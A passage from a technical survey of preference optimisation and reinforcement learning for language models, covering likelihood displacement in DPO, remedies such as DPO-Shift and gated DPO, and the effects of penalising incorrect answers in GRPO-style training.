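Another option is to improve the preferred answers. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) discards pairs whose preferred answer is poor. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of rejected answers made little difference. This conflicts with the claim that negative labels matter most, but it fits D2O's ablations, where the largest gains came from improving the answers that training makes more likely. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to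 select higher-quality samples for Phi-3-mini, helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness improved only from −15.13 to −15.35.

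## Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 3 improves the loss as much as lowering it by 2 while lowering the rejected answer's by 5. The loss therefore permits likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability that Ren and Sutherland observed in off-policy DPO. Whether displacement happens depends on how similar the gradients of the two answers are, and any harm it does depends on which other answers gain probability.

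### When the two gradients overlap

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the DPO weight. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each answer depends on the gradient of the other. The preferred answer loses probability when

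$$g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$$

The gap between the log-probabilities changes by $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The table gives three invented cases, with changes in units of $C$.

| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

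The gap grows equally in the last two cases, even though both answers lose probability in one and gain it in the other. The inner product of two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the preferred answer can lose probability only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's gradient is often longer. Two likely reasons are that a long answer's gradient is the sum of many tokens' gradients, and that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients than likely ones.

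The same training data can make both the preferred and rejected answers more likely in one model and less likely in another. When Yuan and colleagues trained on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences, the log-probabilities of both answers ended higher for Mistral 7B and lower for Llama-3 8B. If the aim is to suppress unsafe answers, the Mistral result is also a failure, because the rejected answers became more likely.

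Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, checked the condition during a DPO run on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The term $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ started positive and later turned negative, and the preferred answers' log-probability rose slowly before declining. They also claim that the preferred answer's probability always changes more favourably than the rejected answer's, which is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. In the second row of the table, the preferred answer is more than four times as likely as the rejected one and loses more probability than it does in absolute terms.

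### Harmless and harmful displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model agrees, and the model replies with a single token. They trained each model for one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest average fall in the preferred token's probability during training for some of the token pairs.

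| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
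| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred token, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier explanations for the drop in the preferred answer's probability were limited model capacity, interference between training examples, answers with several tokens, and the SFT stage. None of these is necessary for the drop, since this experiment used one training example with single-token answers, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without SFT.

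The squeezing effect can't be the whole explanation either. If DPO could adjust each logit independently, then for a pair of single-token answers, raising the preferred token and lowering the rejected one would together cancel the squeezing, and the preferred token would always become more likely. Its probability can fall only because the logits share parameters.

### What the embeddings contribute

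A language model computes the logit of token $z$ as the inner product of two vectors. One is the hidden embedding $h$, which represents the text so far, and the other is the token's own unembedding $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the logit of every token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

Suppose that unembeddings have only two dimensions, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at $(1, 0)$, "No" at $(-1, 0)$ and "Never" at $(-2, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction of their difference, $(1, -1)$, which points towards agreement because "Never" is further from agreement than "No". A step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 3. If the starting probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they become 0.30, 0.69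 and 0.01. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but both have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to "Yes".

This example keeps the unembeddings fixed. Razin and colleagues let them change too, but treat each hidden embedding as a free parameter and assume a very small learning rate. Under these assumptions, they prove that the preferred token tends to lose more probability when its unembedding is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

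For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. From this analysis they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

It has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients, and needs only one forward pass over the data. The derivation replaces a set of coefficients with 1, which Razin and colleagues justify by reporting that the coefficients are mostly positive in practice.

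To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained separate models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers' log-probability for every model, and the lowest-scoring subsets produced increases. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone predicted displacement.

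CHES partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a rejected answer with more tokens usually gives the pair a higher score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. This is consistent with the gradient condition, under which the preferred answer can become less likely only if the rejected answer's gradient has the larger norm.

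Similarity alone is not enough to cause displacement. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates displacement with a pair from UltraFeedback in which both answers are "Female." But identical answers have identical gradients, so their DPO update is zero. The paper's other example is a pair of sentences that both say Dan got a coke out of the cooler. This pair is more relevant because the answers share most of their content but differ in a few words.

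### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested displacement in a safety setting. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model. A second model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model ranked them.

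| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result, since the training didn't encourage helpful answers.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. Most DPO updates therefore trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as in the "No" and "Never" example. The preferred refusals became less likely, and the models began to comply with some requests that they had refused in both samples. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

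These answers came from the initial versions of the models being trained. On-policy sampling should reduce squeezing, but it can also make the two answers in a pair more similar, which increases entanglement.

### The three properties of DPO

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes three tendencies of DPO. The probability of rejected answers drops drastically. Training then degrades into suppressing rejected answers and no longer improves preferred ones. Probability also spreads to answers that are not in the data.

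Their explanation uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the preferred answer and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

With respect to log-probabilities, the derivatives of the DPO loss for the preferred and rejected answers are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink as the gap between the answers grows. The derivatives with respect to probabilities are misleading about the strength of the updates. As the rejected answer becomes very unlikely, its derivative grows towards infinity, while that of the preferred answer shrinks to zero. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.0001, the rejected answer's derivative is 1,000 times larger, but the same change in log-probability changes its probability 1,000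 times less, so the two factors cancel. Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their appendix, where they find that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale.

The three tendencies can still occur for other reasons, such as overlap between the gradients. The toy experiment shows all three. A small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. Four answers were used as preferred answers, four as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred answers gained probability at first but later declined, and the unseen answers gained. The effects were mildest when the preferred and rejected answers began with a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.02, to represent on-policy data. In that setting, the best answer peaked at about 0.6. But the network trained on the same few examples for 500 epochs, whereas DPO on language models often uses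 one.

The language-model experiments used Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters and a dataset of 5,826 mathematics problems. The preferred answers came from Baichuan2-33B or the dataset's official solutions, and the rejected answers came from Baichuan2-33B or a weaker Qwen model. The table gives the change in the preferred answers' average log-probability per token, followed by the share of test answers that GPT-4 judged fully correct.

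| Preferred from | Rejected from | 13B: preferred log-probability | 13B: correct | 33B: preferred log-probability | 33B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 6.0% | – | 25.7% |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | 7.9% | −0.003 | 29.9% |
| Official solutions | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | 4.8% | +0.158 | 29.2% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | 4.3% | +0.002 | 28.2% |
| Official solutions | Qwen | +0.085 | 3.2% | +0.057 | 28.6% |

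For both models, the preferred answers lost probability only when both answers in a pair came from Baichuan2, and these runs also had the best scores. For the 13B model, only this data improved on the starting point. A fall of 0.050 in log-probability per token makes a 200-token answer about 22,000 times less likely. Yan and colleagues instead emphasise that the rejected answers lost the least probability when both answers came from Baichuan2.

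The comparison varies the quality and style of the answers as well as their source. The 13B model trained on answers sampled from the larger model, so its data were only very loosely on-policy. The differences between the 33B runs are also small for a test of 2,000 problems. Even so, the models improved while the log-probability of the preferred answers fell.

The way Yan and colleagues selected pairs may explain why same-model data worked here but not in the refusal experiment. They sampled eight answers to each problem, had GPT-4 choose the best and the worst, and discarded problems whose answers were all good or all bad. The two answers in each pair therefore differed in correctness, while most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two answers of the same type.

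### Strengthening the push on the preferred answer

Most remedies change the relative strength of the two pushes. If the loss pushes the preferred answer up with strength $d_w$ and the rejected answer down with strength $d_l$, Yuan and colleagues show that the preferred answer loses probability when

$$g_w \cdot g_l > \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2$$

In DPO the two strengths are equal, so their ratio is 1. In the second case of the first table, where the inner product is 5 and $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, the preferred answer gains if the strength on the preferred answer is more than 1.25 times the strength on the rejected one.

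The most direct way to raise the ratio is to add an ordinary prediction loss on the preferred answer, $-\gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a DPO weight of 0.5, any $\gamma$ above 0.0125 is enough in this example. Because $\gamma$ stays fixed as the DPO weight falls, the added term dominates once the model has learned the pair. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering the data did.

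The term makes training partly imitation, which is useful only if the preferred answers are worth imitating. In PKU-SafeRLHF, nearly half the pairs contain two unsafe answers, so the term would make many unsafe answers more likely.

DPO-Positive adds the extra push only when the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form given by Yuan and colleagues, it subtracts

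$$\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

from the gap inside the DPO loss. While the preferred answer is below its starting probability, $d_w/d_l$ is $1 + \lambda/\beta$. Otherwise the loss is the same as in DPO. This avoids needless imitation, but a preferred answer that is itself bad still gets protection from losing probability. The method also needs a value for $\lambda$. *Gradient-Gated DPO* discusses DPO-Positive but leaves it out of its experimental comparison of remedies.

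### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which may be constant or change during training. This makes $d_w/d_l$ equal to $1/f$. The table shows DPO-Shift applied to the second case of the first table, at the start of training.

| $f$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3.0 |
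| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Lowering $f$ helps the preferred answer but gives a smaller gap, and if $f$ is too low, the rejected answer becomes more likely too. Yang and colleagues prove this trade-off for a single step and recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. Lowering $f$ helps the preferred answer only when the inner product between the gradients is positive, which they found for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. For the remaining pairs, the factor makes the preferred answer gain less than it would under DPO.

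Yang and colleagues report that DPO-Shift outperformed DPO on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by a language model, and in direct comparisons of answers. Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected answer and has the same effect as a constant $f$. With $f = 0.8$, the share of fully correct answers rose from 29.9% to 30.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a poetry task, performance peaked near $f = 0.8$ and declined as $f$ became smaller.

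*Gradient-Gated DPO* varies the factor from pair to pair. It computes the typical probability per token of the rejected answer, $s$, and multiplies that answer's log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

The factor is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.50 when $s$ is 0.10 and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. DPO therefore works almost normally until the rejected answer becomes unlikely. The gate also makes the gap inside the loss grow more slowly, so the DPO weight stays higher and the gradient that favours the preferred answer stays strong for longer. The method adds less than 5% to training time.

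The next table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH.

| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO, which sets a fixed target for the gap | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO, which sets a target for each answer's reward | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
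| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Of these methods, the gate was best at preventing displacement and preserving unrelated text, though Cal-DPO came close without taking into account how unlikely the rejected answer was. DPO-Shift barely differed from DPO, which suggests that this test used a factor close to 1. Displacement was far from universal. With LLaMA-7B under plain DPO, the preferred answers changed by only −0.06 on Anthropic-HH and gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

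The size of the improvement is uncertain. For the same model, dataset and amount of training, the appendix reports a fall of 4.84 under plain DPO instead of 11.90, and a gain of 3.50 under gating instead of 1.17. Both sets of figures show an improvement, but the two figures for plain DPO differ by about 7, while the results for IPO, Cal-DPO and gated DPO in the table differ by at most about 2.

### Changing the data or the starting point

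Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement without changing the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of CHES that corrects for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and rose more than with the added prediction loss. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

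Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive if people labelled it. Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have the highest scores, so removing those pairs might achieve much of the benefit if the answers are labelled by type. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, and found neither displacement nor a loss of refusals, so no filter was necessary.

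Jian and colleagues link SFT and DPO in a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem is SFT, which provides a good starting point, and the outer problem is DPO with the penalty

$$\gamma \max\big(0,\; \|g_l\| - \|g_w\|\big)$$

The preferred answer can become less likely only if the rejected answer has a longer gradient, which the penalty discourages. But if the preferred answer has the longer gradient, the rejected answer isn't guaranteed to become less likely, as in the third case of the first table. Jian and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that it need not hurt performance as long as the gap between the two answers keeps growing. In principle, the penalty also takes a lot of computation, because minimising the length of a gradient requires second derivatives.

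Jian and colleagues motivate their method with a small experiment on the question "11 × 12 = ?". They trained a Qwen2.5 model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most likely answer, which they did not count as preferred. As intended, the correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely. Checking only the preferred answers would have missed this problem, because no displacement occurred. They report better reasoning accuracy with their method than with standard DPO.

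### Log-probabilities and final quality

A long answer has so little probability that a change in it hardly matters in itself. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred answers had an average log-probability of about −90 after SFT, or a probability near $10^{-39}$. The model would almost never produce that exact text, and a further fall frees almost no probability for other answers. The fall matters because the same parameters also control the probabilities of similar answers. If good paraphrases become more likely as the original becomes less likely, the model may improve. In the single-token experiments, however, the preferred answer held most of the probability, so its fall directly changed the model's behaviour.

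The refusal experiment is the best evidence that displacement can do real damage, because Razin and colleagues measured behaviour as well as log-probabilities. The added prediction loss and the filter both prevented the drop in refusals. The added loss is the cleaner test because it left the training pairs unchanged.

Evidence from more general tasks is much weaker. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the best models were those whose preferred answers became less likely. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both answers before DPO. It gave better answers according to both of their judges, but it did not reduce displacement at all in the tests reported in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. The two studies used different models, but together their results suggest that a remedy can improve quality without preventing displacement. Razin and colleagues themselves infer from DPO's success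 at general instruction following that displacement is often benign there.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* tests quality on only 30 prompts, with a language model choosing which of two answers is closer in meaning to a reference. It reports win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% for the gated models across 32 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same prompts and several of the same models, so the results are not independent. Each win rate is supposed to combine two runs of 30 two-way choices, but 60 such choices cannot produce a rate of 52.0% or 68.7%. Models trained with and without the gate often repeated phrases endlessly, and the judge sometimes chose a repetitive answer because it was closer to the topic.

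## Reinforcement learning from correct and incorrect answers

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so each answer can be labelled without comparing it with another. Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, the program gives each a reward of +1 or −1, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Because each answer is either rewarded or penalised, researchers can easily train on only the correct or only the incorrect ones. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues tried this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* and found that penalising incorrect answers was often enough to match PPO and GRPO. But other experiments that relied heavily on penalties became unstable, and work that trains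 on answers from a different model favours weaker penalties.

### Switching off one of the two pushes

Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) trains only on the correct sampled answers, and NSR trains only on the incorrect ones. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

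The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 competition-style problems in the MATH training set. Each round took 1,024 problems and sampled eight answers to each from the current model. The PPO and GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, but the PSR and NSR runs did not, because Zhu and colleagues found that PSR and NSR worked better without it.

For testing, they sampled 256 answers to each problem and calculated Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of the $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

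$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts earns about 0.4% of full credit in Pass@1 but full credit in Pass@256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while Pass@256 measures how many it can solve at all.

| Training | MATH: Pass@1 | MATH: Pass@16 | MATH: Pass@256 | AIME 2025: Pass@1 | AIME 2025: Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
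| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with positives weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, PSR raised Pass@1 by 10.9 points but did worse than the untrained model from $k = 4$ upwards. NSR raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points without any loss at $k = 256$, although it never trained on a correct answer. The differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because it has only 30 problems, all very hard. Each problem changes Pass@256 by 3.3 points, so NSR's lead over GRPO comes from a single problem.

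The entropy curves fit these results. On test problems, entropy stayed near its starting level under NSR and dropped quickly under PSR. Entropy under PPO and GRPO was in between, with a slight recovery late in the PPO run. When the model always chose its most likely token, PSR improved fastest at first, but it soon levelled off and the other methods overtook it. A short run judged on Pass@1 alone could therefore have made PSR look like the best method.

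Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning. They trained it in its non-reasoning mode, which performs worse. On MATH, NSR reached 94.0 on Pass@1 and 98.0 on Pass@64, and GRPO reached 93.9 and 98.2. Both were close to the reasoning mode's scores of 94.5 and 97.8. PSR brought no improvement and lowered scores on MATH. The model already had this ability, so the experiment tests how well each method brings it out, not whether penalties can teach something new.

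Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE combines learning from correct and incorrect answers, giving correct ones a reward of 0.1 and incorrect ones −1. On MATH, it matched PPO's Pass@1 and kept nearly all of NSR's advantage at large $k$.

### Two losses with the same average gradient

Zhu and colleagues treat PSR and NSR as two distinct ways of learning, but their losses differ only by a constant. Every answer is either correct or incorrect, so the two sums of probabilities add up to one, and

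$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$$

The gradients are therefore identical. The weighted mix's gradient differs only in length, because its rewards of 0.1 and −1 are rewards of 1.1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from both. With unlimited samples from the current model and very small steps, all three methods would move the model in the same direction.

Real training uses eight samples per problem, and the sampling noise affects PSR and NSR on different problems. Suppose the model always solves a certain problem, half the time by algebra and half the time with a diagram. PSR reinforces whichever approach the model samples. These updates cancel on average, but nothing corrects a chance imbalance, so over many rounds the model tends to settle on one approach. NSR makes no update on this problem. On a problem the model never solves, NSR keeps updating the model, while PSR makes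 no update.

If the gradients of individual answers have similar lengths, the average squared length of an update is proportional to the share of answers that trigger one, which are the correct answers for PSR and the incorrect answers for NSR. This average is three times as large for PSR as for NSR at 75% accuracy, but 19 times as large for NSR as for PSR at 5% accuracy. This suggests that NSR's advantage depends partly on the model already solving most of its training problems, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably did.

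The equality holds only approximately in the actual training runs, because training averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, clips the probability ratio, and makes several updates from each round of samples. Since the ideal objectives are the same, any explanation of why NSR preserves diversity has to rely on such details or on noise.

### Three explanations for NSR

Zhu and colleagues instead explain the results by three features of the NSR gradient. They derive them by differentiating the token probability $p$, but the loss they trained with uses the ratio of $p$ to its value at sampling. Dividing by that value removes a factor of $p$ from the gradient, as in PPO. The table shows how much each version of the gradient lowers the logit of a penalised token on the first update after sampling, before multiplying by the learning rate.

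| Probability of the token | Gradient they analysed | Gradient of the loss they trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

One claim is that NSR protects what the model learned in pretraining, because it hardly penalises tokens the model is very confident about, such as ordinary grammar in an incorrect answer. This is true of both gradients. But for the same reason, NSR has little effect on a wrong step that the model makes with 99% confidence.

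They also argue that NSR spreads the lost probability over plausible alternatives, because each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. But the table shows that the loss they trained with has a large gradient on unlikely tokens, so it can cause squeezing. On-policy sampling limits this effect.

Some evidence supports the idea that alternatives should gain probability according to how much the model already assigns them. Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, makes confident tokens less likely and implausible ones more likely. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised entropy indiscriminately in this way as a control in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, and the model became less accurate and more repetitive.

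The remaining explanation is that NSR stops updating on a problem once the model answers it correctly. This is the most convincing of the three because it holds for either gradient and is consistent with the sampling-noise account. However, NSR never stops updating on problems that the model can't solve or whose reference answer is wrong, so the explanation does not apply to them.

### When penalties dominate for too long

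Zhu and colleagues report that NSR's results decline noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps, which did not happen with the weighted mix. They conclude that some positive reinforcement may be necessary, and suggest using NSR as a warm-up before standard reinforcement learning. The decline may occur because the incorrect answers left late in training come mostly from problems that are too hard for the model, so penalising them adds noise but little information about how to improve.

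Yu and colleagues approached the question through GRPO. It scores each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the answers to a problem is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

When seven of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the incorrect one has an advantage of −2.65. The positive and negative advantages always have totals of equal size, which Yu and colleagues call advantage symmetry. If all eight answers are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the problem gives GRPO no training signal.

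They broke the symmetry by multiplying the positive advantages by 10 in one run and dividing them by 10 in another. They trained two models on MATH: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the NSR experiments also used, and the general-purpose Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the Qwen model, entropy fell faster with stronger positives than under any other method, and Pass@k was worse for $k$ above 16 on MATH and AIME 2025. With weaker positives, entropy kept rising, and Pass@k was better than under ordinary GRPO on all three test sets and about level with the untrained model at $k = 256$. These Qwen results support the finding that extra weight on penalties preserves diversity, but they come from the same model and training data as the original experiment.

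Yu and colleagues also warn that the run with dominant penalties can become unstable late in training, when incorrect answers in which the model is overconfident displace correct ones. Weighted-REINFORCE also reduces positive rewards to a tenth, and its runs were stable, but it weights individual answers differently. When seven of eight answers are correct, Weighted-REINFORCE gives the incorrect answer 10 times the weight of each correct one. The modified GRPO gives it 70 times the weight, because GRPO had already given it seven times the weight before the change. Such groups become more common as the model improves, which could explain why the modified GRPO is less stable, but nobody has tested this directly.

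Their remedy, A-GRAE, multiplies positive advantages by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\omega}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\omega$ is the average reward in the batch and $\alpha$ is a constant. Correct answers count for less early in training, when the model gets few right, and regain their full weight as it improves. On MATH, A-GRAE raised GRPO's Pass@1 from 76.5 to 78.3 and its Pass@256 from 95.0 to 96.5. The method also shifts attention from easy to hard problems during training, so these gains don't measure the effect of the changing positive weight alone. The paper includes Weighted-REINFORCE in its comparison, but the figures match those of Zhu and colleagues almost digit for digit, so they are not an independent replication.

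### Correct answers that barely gain

DPO can make a preferred answer less likely because the gradients of the two answers overlap. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a similar problem in GRPO. They call it lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when the log-probability of a correct answer falls during training or rises by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

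$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

To measure it, they sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they restored the original model, made a single GRPO update, and recorded the average change in log-probability of the correct answers. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. They tested two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems.

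For many questions, the correct answers gained very little probability under GRPO, and for a considerable share of the DeepSeek model's questions they lost probability. Removing the penalties often made the gain several times larger. Since the model, question and answers were the same in both updates, the penalties must have caused the difference.

The effect was strongest where an incorrect answer was nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so it also penalises the valid steps that such an answer shares with correct ones. Under the paper's theorem, which treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and assumes infinitely small training steps, a token in an incorrect answer does more harm to a correct answer when the model's hidden embedding and prediction error at that token are similar to those at tokens in the correct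 answer. GRPO's weights make the problem worse on easy questions, where the single near miss gets by far the largest weight.

Small gains in the log-probability of correct answers don't necessarily mean worse results. Removing the penalties for incorrect answers prevents displacement but also removes useful information. When Deng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH without any penalties, its average score was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. For some questions, the model's correct answers gained more log-probability with penalties than without them.

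Negative token hidden reward (NTHR) reduces the penalty only on selected tokens in incorrect answers. It uses the correct answers in the group to find the tokens that do most to lower the probability of correct answers, and weakens the penalty on those. Its developers report consistent gains over GRPO on mathematics tests for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### A spiral in search agents

Lazy displacement becomes more serious when a model uses an outside tool over several turns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer factual questions by writing search queries and reading passages from Wikipedia. They trained the models with Search-R1, an existing method that bases the reward on the final answer and leaves the retrieved text out of the loss.

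In a run on the Natural Questions dataset, the log-probability of correct answers hardly changed at first as the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the log-probability declined slowly while the reward kept improving and the gradient norm stayed steady. After about step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradient norm exploded and the reward fell.

Deng and colleagues call the last phase a death spiral. Penalising incorrect answers also lowers the probability of similar correct ones. The model then assigns low probability to more of the tokens it generates, and unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, so the next penalties do more damage. In single-update tests on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, correct answers became less likely for more than half of the sampled questions between steps 120 and 140.

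Two features of search make the spiral more likely. First, incorrect answers often begin with a good query. By step 140, about 60% of the first queries in incorrect answers retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct answer, yet GRPO penalised these queries too. Second, although the queries and answers are on-policy, they follow retrieved passages that the model would not have written itself. The more of these passages the context contains, the less probability the model assigns to its own next words.

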